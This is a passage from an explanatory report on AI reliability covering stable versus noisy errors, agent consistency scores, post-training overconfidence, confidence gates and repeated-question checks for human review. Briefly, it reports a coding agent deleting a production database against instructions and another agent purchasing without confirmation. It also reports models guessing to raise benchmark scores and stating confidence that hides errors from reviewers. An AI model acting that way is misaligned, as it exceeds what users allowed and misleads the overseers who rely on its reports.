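Engineers also have reason to prefer stable faults. If a program fails every time it receives a certain input, they can rerun that input to find the cause and check the repair. If it fails on only some runs, they may need many runs to see the fault even once. The calculation is the same as for random spot-checks. Engineers need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of runs, since $1 - 0.99^{299} \approx 0.95$, and about 3,000 for one that appears in 0.1% of runs.

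Confirming a repair takes just as long. If the repair did nothing, a fault with a 1% rate would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 299 runs. If the repair only halved the rate, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 22%, and the engineers could easily conclude that they had fixed the problem.

The comparison is a little biased against noisy faults, because it assumes that the engineers already have an input that triggers the stable one. If a stable fault affects 1% of inputs and the engineers try inputs at random, they also need about 300 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Stability saves them work only once they have found an input that triggers the fault.

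A trained model can also be harder to repair than ordinary software. Developers can add a separate check for a known fault, but if they update the model itself, it may start to fail on cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues report from earlier experiments that an update can make a system more accurate and still worsen its users' results, because users continue to trust it where it used to be reliable. A stable error may therefore last only until the next update, after which what users have learned about it may no longer apply.

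### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a similar point about debugging. One agent may fail on the same tasks in every run, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time. Developers can investigate the first agent's failures and put guardrails around them, but this is much harder with the second.

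The researchers ran each task five times to measure the difference. If the agent succeeded in a share $s$ of the runs, its consistency score for that task is $(2s - 1)^2$. Its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, and a split of four to one gives 0.36. An airline agent that approved the same refund request three times and refused it twice would score 0.04.

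Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. After each task, they asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. They measured calibration and discrimination, and combined the two in a single score. To compute it, they rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1, counted a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracted the average squared gap between rating and outcome from 1. An agent that was 90% confident has a squared gap of 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. An agent could do well on this measure even if its failures followed no pattern a user could learn, as long as its confidence dropped when it failed.

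The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems that required web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer service cases. Where a model's settings allowed it, the researchers switched off the randomness in choosing tokens. The remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding differences and server load.

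Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 14–20% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means that it did so for 47–70%. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded 75–80% of the time, all scored at least 0.81. These scores replace lower ones in a February preprint, whose formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree.

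Stated confidence did little to distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. One agent succeeded on 80% of tasks and had an AUROC of 0.54. Its user would know roughly how often to expect a failure but have almost no indication of which results to check.

An agent can score high on consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate agent succeeded only 17% of the time, yet scored 0.80 for this reason. The measure also doesn't show how many of the errors were stable, because it records only success or failure. An agent that fails in five different ways scores the same as one that makes the same mistake five times. Five runs would also probably miss a rare fault, since one that occurs in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of not appearing in any of them.

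### Actions that cannot be undone

Noise is fairly easy to deal with in a chatbot that answers questions, because someone can ask again and compare the answers. An agent may not get a second attempt. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that the more agents do on their own, the more reliable they need to be. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can reject a bad one, but an autonomous agent acts without that review.

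Small risks add up quickly over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip that nobody can reverse, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

For only 1% of runs to contain a slip, the chance of one at each step would have to be about 0.01%. The 63% figure depends heavily on slips being independent. If they tend to cluster in a few runs, a smaller share of runs will contain any. On the other hand, Hägele and colleagues found that failures become more variable as tasks get longer.

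Stable faults can do the same damage the first time an agent does a task. If an agent always makes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of situations, and each of the 100 steps presents a new situation, the chance of failure is again 63%. But a rehearsal can rule out stable faults. If the agent completes the task on a copy of the database, the developers know that a stable fault will not occur when it does the same task on the real one. With noisy faults, the risk on the real database is still 63% after a perfect rehearsal.

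An agent can partly remedy noise even here by repeating each decision before it acts. Suppose it works out each step three times and takes the action that at least two attempts agree on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is at most about 0.03% per step, or about 3% over 100 steps. This triples the computation needed for each decision and does not correct stable faults. It also works less well if the three attempts tend to go wrong together.

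### Learning without feedback

The arguments about learning and repair both assume that someone eventually finds out which outputs were wrong. Marvin's users found out after every round, but someone reviewing AI outputs without known answers may not. Suppose a reviewer recognizes only one error in five and takes the rest for correct answers. In a region where the system is wrong 85% of the time, the reviewer will see it fail 17% of the time. With the payoffs in the Marvin game, accepting the system's advice is worthwhile whenever it fails less than 20% of the time. The reviewer would therefore learn to trust the system in a region where it is usually wrong, and more practice would only strengthen that trust.

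People may also adopt the AI system's error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, on how people acquire an AI system's biases. Warnings reduced the effect. An overseer who does acquire the bias is then less likely to notice the stable error.

Someone who does not know the right answer can still detect a noisy error. If an airline's AI agent approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday, at least one decision was wrong, whatever the policy says. If it wrongly approves both, the decisions match, and a developer who tests a new version against the old version's decisions will mistake the error for the correct result.

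Many agent failures come to light without special review. Someone notices a missing database, and customers complain about wrong charges, though they are less likely to complain about refunds they should not have received. Where such feedback is dependable, a stable fault may cause one damaging incident before someone fixes it, while a noisy fault can cause several before anyone reproduces it. In the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe, by contrast, the first clear feedback may come only after the developers have released the system.

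## Does a model's confidence reveal its errors?

Much of the dispute depends on how often wrong answers come with low confidence, which researchers can measure. A confidence gate works well only if most errors, stable or noisy, come with low confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2022 in which language models stated well-calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Later studies more often found overconfidence. Several of them link this to post-training, the stage in which developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

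### Token probabilities before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues compared five open models with their base versions. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions with randomness switched off. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted the wrong answers that scored at least 0.95.

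| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 0.066 | 0.371 |

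The post-trained models also got 14–24% more questions wrong, but that increase is far too small to explain a tenfold rise in confident errors. Post-training mainly raised the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, both right and wrong.

If a gate accepted every answer to which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.95, 3–4% of the accepted answers from the base models would be wrong, which is about the error rate those probabilities imply. With the post-trained models, 11–26% would be wrong.

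Even so, between 84% and 95% of the post-trained models' wrong answers had confidence below 0.95, so the gate would send them to a reviewer. It would also send many right answers, and reviewers would have to read 60–76% of all the models' answers. The questions were hard for these models, which got more than half of them wrong, and that share would be smaller on easier questions.

Post-training severely damaged calibration, but token probability still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. Right answers from the post-trained models were four to ten times as likely as wrong ones to reach a probability of 0.95.

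Part of the increase may come from differences in prompting. Base models received a few example questions and answers, while post-trained models received the question in a chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the base-model prompt, confident errors were still 4.1 to 13.7 times as common as in the base versions. The researchers conclude that changes to the models account for most of the increase. However, only 15–51% of the additional errors remained without the chat format, which suggests a more even split. The exact multiples are also somewhat uncertain, because the counts for Qwen3-8B differ considerably between this test and the main one. The split matters little to someone reviewing a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot uses the chat format anyway.

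### A possible cause and a partial remedy

Huang and colleagues looked inside the models to see where the confidence comes from. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral-7B), and a technique called the logit lens converts the signals at any layer into scores for each possible next token. For answers that ended up confident, the top two tokens had nearly equal scores through about the first 26 layers. Within the next three layers, the gap grew to more than 4 points. A 4-point gap makes the top token $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the runner-up.

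Confident right answers followed the same path, so the late jump can't be used to detect an error. The few confident errors that base models made also showed this jump. Post-training changed how often wrong answers took this path. In more than 35% of confident errors, the token for the right answer ranked below 50th, so many of these errors were not near misses.

Huang and colleagues attribute the change partly to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of post-training. DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let $d$ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and let $\beta$ be a constant that the developer chooses. Training tries to reduce

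$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(\beta d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This loss shrinks as $d$ grows but never reaches zero, so training always puts some pressure on the model to widen the gap. This is true even when the model does not know the fact in question, and the model can then reduce the loss only by becoming more certain of an answer it has no grounds for.

Their remedy caps $\beta d$, so widening the gap beyond the cap no longer reduces the loss. The cap is 3.8 where the starting model was certain and falls towards 1.4 where it was unsure.

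The cap's effect depends heavily on how long training lasts. Huang and colleagues started with a Mistral-7B model that made 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the data, the model made 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the capped version, a difference of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap, which is the 35.3% reduction highlighted in the paper. Accuracy was also higher with the cap, at 47.6% against 43.8%. So the cap mostly prevented new confident errors during prolonged training and removed few existing ones.

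It also made no real difference on Qwen3-8B, where DPO had not widened the gap much. Yet Qwen3-8B had shown the largest increase, at 35.4 times. Its developers may have used different data or methods, but the result suggests that DPO's lack of a ceiling is at most one of several causes.

Fixes that don't change the trained model did even less. Huang and colleagues tried five, and none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6%, but the model then kept only about two-thirds of its correct answers.

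### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then asked the same questions in two other settings. In one, the user wrote like a child who needed help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob were taking a hard test, and the text contained small deliberate mistakes. In these settings, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

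The researchers measured the certainty of these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the setting and the measure. In their related *HACK* paper, Simhi and colleagues report a range of 9–43%.

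"Certain" is a weaker label here than in the work of Huang and colleagues. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the cut-off was a probability of only 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. For the post-trained version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which fits the pattern Huang and colleagues found. OpenAI noticed a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023. The problem persisted in larger models, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

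The choice of measure affects which errors count as certain, as well as how many. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of certain errors that Mistral-7B made on trivia questions in the two settings. When they measured certainty by token probability, 28% of the questions that appeared in either set appeared in both. When they used semantic entropy, only 16% did. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4–5%, so neither result looks like chance, but an overseer who switched measures would be looking at a different list of suspected errors.

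These percentages don't measure what share of errors in ordinary use are confident, because they exclude every error that comes from ignorance and are based on prompts that tended to cause mistakes. They do show that a model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has the right one available, so teaching it more facts would not be enough to prevent confident errors.

### Why guessing pays

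Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the OpenAI paper that reported that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. They compare a language model to a student guessing on a multiple-choice exam. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

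Their proposal is to penalize errors more than abstentions. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only when

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold rises to 75%.

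This incentive explains why a model answers without hedging when it is unsure, but not why its token probabilities would be high, because a guess earns the same point whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.99. Huang and colleagues found that post-training also raises those probabilities, so the incentive explains only part of the problem.

At least one prominent test, AA-Omniscience from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, now takes wrong answers into account by balancing a model's recall of facts against its tendency to invent them. It also reports a "hallucination rate", how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest overall score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, the model got 12%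 wrong and declined the other 9%. It would then have guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%. The far smaller LFM3-1.7B comes next with 8%, so a model can do well on this measure without knowing much. *Behold Mythos!* reported the reverse for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which came first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Newer models do not necessarily guess less. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

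### Stated confidence in frontier models

Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the comparison by Huang and colleagues on the most capable commercial models, because companies often withhold the token probabilities and seldom release a base version to compare against. Researchers mostly prompt these models to give their confidence as a number instead. The tenfold increase in confident errors is therefore still a finding about small open models, and the evidence on larger models uses a different measure of confidence.

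That evidence is mixed. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some needed careful calculation, some asked for a specific word from a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% would score

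$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was badly overconfident on the calculation, spatial and book questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on every type of question, so post-training does not always leave a model overconfident.

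If reviewers check only the answers below a confidence threshold, calibration matters most at the top of the scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured this on a task in which models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar overall calibration errors, from 0.12 to 0.13. But at the highest level of stated confidence, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A reviewer could reasonably skip GPT-5.2's most confident answers on this task, but not Gemini 3.1's.

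The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On logic problems, GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.483 beforehand, while calibration errors on trivia questions were much lower. Working through a problem often improved the estimate, but it could also make it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on the logic problems rose from 0.341 before reasoning to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. This is a problem for reviewers, because a long chain of reasoning often makes an answer look trustworthy.

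Good calibration on an easy test can also mislead, because a model whose stated confidence is nearly always about 98% will look calibrated on easy questions and overconfident on harder ones. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 97.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was almost the same, at 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. On a harder task, finding facts scattered across a folder of financial documents, Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

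Ranking is somewhat more robust, even on problems at the limit of what models can do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The 50% cutoff had excluded the conjectures with the lowest chances, which makes the remaining ones harder to rank.

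### What a confidence gate costs reviewers

Calibration studies only suggest how well a confidence gate would work. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* tested this more directly, on 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash across four benchmarks. Stated confidence was a meaningful signal on the three question-answering benchmarks (school math, general knowledge and common misconceptions) but was of little use on software engineering tasks. The study was small, the models are no longer recent, and its author trusts the difference between domains more than the exact figures. If that difference holds up, confidence gates work worst on software engineering, the kind of work companies now most often give to AI agents.

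In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much human review different agents would need to reach a given level of reliability. They had 16 agents audit 750 hospital records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold and the other half to test it.

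If the gate accepts a share $c$ of the cases, the agent is right on a share $a$ of those, and reviewers settle the others correctly with probability $a_h$, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,a_h$$

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and required evidence that overall reliability was at least 76%. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review. The last row of the table follows from the formula and the paper's reported reliability.

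| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy on cases that nobody reviewed | about 78% | about 84% |

Although accuracy was the same, Sonnet 5 reached higher reliability with a quarter less review because its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

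These figures roughly suggest that low confidence marked most of the two agents' errors but missed many. If accuracy was about the same in both halves of the data, about 40% of Sonnet 5's errors and nearly half of GPT-5.4's were in cases that nobody reviewed. Reviewing the same number of cases at random would have left about 70% and 61% of the errors unreviewed. The gate was therefore better than chance for both agents, though not by much for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and had almost no relation to accuracy.

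Some agents gave too few different confidence values for a gate to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and only reviewing every case met the target. Coarse values can also distort comparisons between agents at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. This problem does not affect the comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, because the agent with less review also ended up more reliable.

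Choosing the threshold can also introduce error. If 90% of the answers a gate accepts are right, a sample of 100 still has about a 6% chance of containing at least 95 right answers, and trying many thresholds on the same sample makes such a lucky result more likely. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models trained for calibration that choose among options supplied by a program and return a probability for each. The probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. But when Brom and Weigang chose a threshold because it looked accurate enough on a sample, the required accuracy did not hold in 147 of 190 evaluations. When they used a method that allows for sampling error, it held in all 190.

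Such a guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold for 95% accuracy on English text, it held in only 8 of 51 other language settings, and a threshold set on clean text failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) showed that an AI judge that decides only when it is confident can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. That guarantee covers agreement rather than correctness, so an error that the judge and the people share still counts as agreement.

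The gate helps only if reviewers can solve the cases it sends them. The hospital study assumed they would be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 would have missed the target if reviewers had been right less than about 80% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they had been right less than about 68% of the time. Cases on which a model is unsure may well be hard for people too. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people working on such cases were right 28.4% of the time by themselves and 38.3% when they could see the AI's two best answers. The AI alone was right on 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little from catching the AI's mistakes.

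## Do repeated or reworded questions reveal the errors?

Asking a model again can expose wrong answers that skipped human review because the model's confidence was high, but only if those answers change. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a model repeats a confident error when asked again.

### How a consistency check works

A consistency check has four steps:

1. Collect several answers. The software can put the same question to the model several times with the randomness on, or rewrite the question in several ways and ask each version once.
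2. Group the answers that mean the same. For names and numbers, it is usually enough to compare the text after removing punctuation and allowing for known aliases. Longer answers need the same grouping as semantic entropy.
3. Measure how far the answers agree, for example by sample agreement or semantic entropy.
4. Accept the answer if agreement is high enough. Otherwise withhold it or send it to a reviewer.

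Suppose a model has given a wrong answer that it gives with probability $p$ on each attempt. If someone asks $k$ more times, the chance that at least one new answer differs is

$$1 - p^{k}$$

If a model makes an error half the time, five more independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one answer without it. That chance falls to 41% for an error the model makes 90% of the time, and to 5% for one it makes 99% of the time.

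By the same formula, a model that gives a right answer 90% of the time also has a 41% chance of producing a disagreement in five more attempts. The check helps only if right answers repeat more reliably than wrong ones, which is the consistency hypothesis. Xiao and colleagues tested it on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database query writing. They compared how closely right and wrong answers resembled the model's other answers to the same question, and found that the hypothesis held widely. But this is a difference in averages, and a model can still make the same mistake nearly every time on some questions. Its wrong answers to those questions closely resemble its other answers.

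Each attempt should also start in a new conversation, because a challenge such as "Are you sure?" in the same chat can itself change the answer. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash math questions and then told it nine times to think again. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they repeated the question without a challenge, accuracy moved by only 0.2–2.8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when they told it in each follow-up that it was wrong and reworded the question. Both models are old, and GPT-4o lost only about five points under the same treatment on a general-knowledge test.

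He and colleagues could predict this drift from two numbers: the chance $a$ that a challenge turns a right answer wrong, and the chance $b$ that it turns a wrong answer right. After many challenges, accuracy settles at

$$\frac{b}{a + b}$$

If $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 5%, accuracy settles at 33%, regardless of its starting level. A model that changes its answer under pressure may have been right the first time.

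### Near-certain errors usually come back

Huang and colleagues took errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95 and sampled ten new answers to each question. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $q_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks it with probability

$$\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

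At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make it pick the most likely token more often. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the only other candidate has 0.1, the software picks the first 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.7.

At that temperature, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's near-certain errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's came back unchanged. At 0.2, over 94% came back unchanged for both models, and at 1.0, 44.1% did for Mistral-7B and 49.5% for Qwen3-8B.

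The paper describes these figures in some places as a share of the errors and in others as a share of the new answers. The first reading fits the probabilities better. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a probability of $0.95^4$, or about 0.81, so at a temperature of 1 at least 81% of new answers should match it, far more than 44%. The chance that all ten match is lower, about 13% for an average token probability of 0.95 and 45% for 0.98, which is consistent with the reported figures.

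This arithmetic means that a short answer with a high token probability will usually recur when the same question is asked again. Confidence and stability are still separate properties, because a model may answer a reworded question differently. But repeating the same question draws on the same probabilities, so an overseer who already has them learns very little from the repetition.

The rest of the evidence from Huang and colleagues is consistent with this. They took 500 near-certain errors and 500 near-certain right answers from each model and ranked them by agreement among ten samples. Agreement separated right answers from errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. Token probability did better on the same answers, at 0.661 and 0.723. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made more of the errors vary across samples but improved the AUROC for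 agreement by only about 0.01, presumably because right answers varied more too.

Semantic entropy also did much worse after post-training, with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Huang and colleagues give these scores while discussing errors with a token probability of at least 0.95, so the scores may not apply to less confident answers.

As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues tried sampling five answers and withholding the result unless at least three agreed. Across four models, this removed 1.5–6.3% of the near-certain errors, while a control run with no safeguard removed 0.5–3.7%. The rule is lenient, because an error that a model makes on 70% of attempts has an 84% chance of appearing in at least three of five answers. A stricter rule would have caught more errors but also withheld more right answers, and the researchers wanted to keep at least 97% of those.

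*Too Consistent to Detect* reports a similar difficulty with errors selected because the model gives the same wrong answer consistently. A consistency check misses such errors by definition, but all four types of detection method evaluated in the paper struggled with them. The paper proposes using signals from inside a second model to detect them.

Most errors are not both confident and consistent. Only about 11% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers had a token probability of at least 0.95. If 68.4% of those came back unchanged ten times, about 7% of its wrong answers would pass both a confidence gate and the repetition test. For Qwen3-8B, the share would be about 9%. On these questions, which were hard for both models, such errors would still make up 4–6% of all answers.

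### Errors that sound sure often change

Apple lets outside developers use its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters, in their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether a user or developer could tell when this model was wrong. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, yet 67.9% of the answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80. Stated confidence did not help to identify the wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

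The features of an answer that a user could see also barely helped to identify errors. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 of these features, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. On about 3,000 answers with high stated confidence, its AUROC was only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Checking whether five answers to the same question agreed revealed errors much better than any single-answer signal tested. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on grade-school math. The best single-answer signal was the answer's length, which reached 0.680 on math but only 0.513 on trivia.

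The researchers then had the software withhold an answer when disagreement among the five samples exceeded a threshold they had tuned on separate questions. One test used questions built on a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that does not exist. The model should decline these or correct the premise. The check reduced the share of questions to which the model confidently made up an answer from 75.0% of 76 to 2.6%, or two questions.

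That result looks better than it is, because withholding an answer is always correct on these questions. Software that withheld everything would score 0%. The test on 103 ordinary trivia questions gives a better idea of the cost:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers given | 59 | 5 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 74 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 42.7% | 82.8% |

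The check removed 54 of the 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 44 right ones. Its coverage, the share of questions that still got an answer, was 28.2%. The share of false-premise questions that got a made-up answer fell to 2.6%. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have reduced it only to about 21%, which shows that invented answers vary more than most.

Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on what happens to the withheld answers. A reviewer who can look them up will recover the 20 right ones, but must read 74 of the 103 answers. A phone app with no reviewer would leave most questions unanswered and need about five times the computation, which drains the battery. The samples are also small and come from one model at one threshold.

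### Why the two results differ

The two studies selected different errors. Huang and colleagues used token probability, while Pandey and colleagues used stated confidence, which was high for almost every answer and so barely narrowed the selection. Apple's software does not give developers token probabilities, so Pandey and colleagues could not rule out that many errors that sounded certain had a low probability.

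The AUROC scores also cover different ranges of answers. Pandey and colleagues ranked all the answers in their test. Huang and colleagues ranked only those with a token probability of at least 0.95, which left out about nine in ten of Mistral-7B's wrong answers. Because token probability largely determines how often a short answer repeats, this cutoff also removed most of the variation that a consistency check depends on. A low score on the remaining answers is therefore little evidence of how well the check would work on the excluded ones.

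The thresholds also account for part of the gap. Pandey and colleagues removed 92% of the wrong answers but also 45% of the right ones. When Huang and colleagues took a vote, they removed at most 1.4% of the right answers but very few of the wrong ones.

Differences between the tasks probably matter less, because both studies used questions from the same trivia collection, but they may explain some of the other results. When a question rests on a false premise, a model has no fact to recall, so its invented answers can easily differ between attempts. A math solution has many steps at which two attempts can diverge.

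The models also differ in size and training. Post-training can make variation between answers less informative, as the fall in semantic entropy's AUROC suggests, and Apple's post-training may have done this less than Mistral-7B's or Qwen3-8B's. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same check on one model and report its scores for all answers and for the near-certain ones alone.

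Until someone does that, the most plausible reading is that many errors that sound sure change when the question is repeated, while most errors with near-certain token probabilities stay the same. If so, an overseer who sees only the text can learn a lot by asking again. An overseer who already uses token probabilities to decide what to review will learn much less about the answers that were not selected for review.

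### Rewording the question

Rewording a question changes the model's input, so it can change the token probabilities themselves. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of rewording that predate ChatGPT. Gan and Ng found in 2019 that question-answering systems lost accuracy on reworded questions, and Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that language models often answered reworded factual queries inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues later found that changes in formatting alone could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

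Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. A model rewrote each question in several ways, for instance by reordering its clauses or making it more formal. The researchers discarded versions that were worded too much like the original or that failed either of two automated tests of whether the meaning was the same. People who checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs of original and reworded questions agreed with the tests 92–98% of the time. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so any differences between them came from the wording.

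Each answer to a factual question was labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording got a different label from the most common label among answers to the rewordings. It exceeded 23% in the worst cases, while overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers because gains and losses cancel out. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1%, but its accuracy was 16.9% both before and after rewording. It lost 33.8% of its right answers and corrected 6.9% of the others, and each change shifted accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In the remaining mismatches, the model gave a wrong answer to one wording and did not attempt the other.

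A stronger model gives a better idea of what an overseer could gain. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so of 1,000 answers, about 763 would be right and 237 would not. The table shows the results of two checks on these answers. The strict check flags an answer if the different wordings produce more than one label. The lenient check flags it only if the label for the original wording differs from the majority label.

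| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Not right, and the check catches it | 128 of 237 | 47 of 237 |
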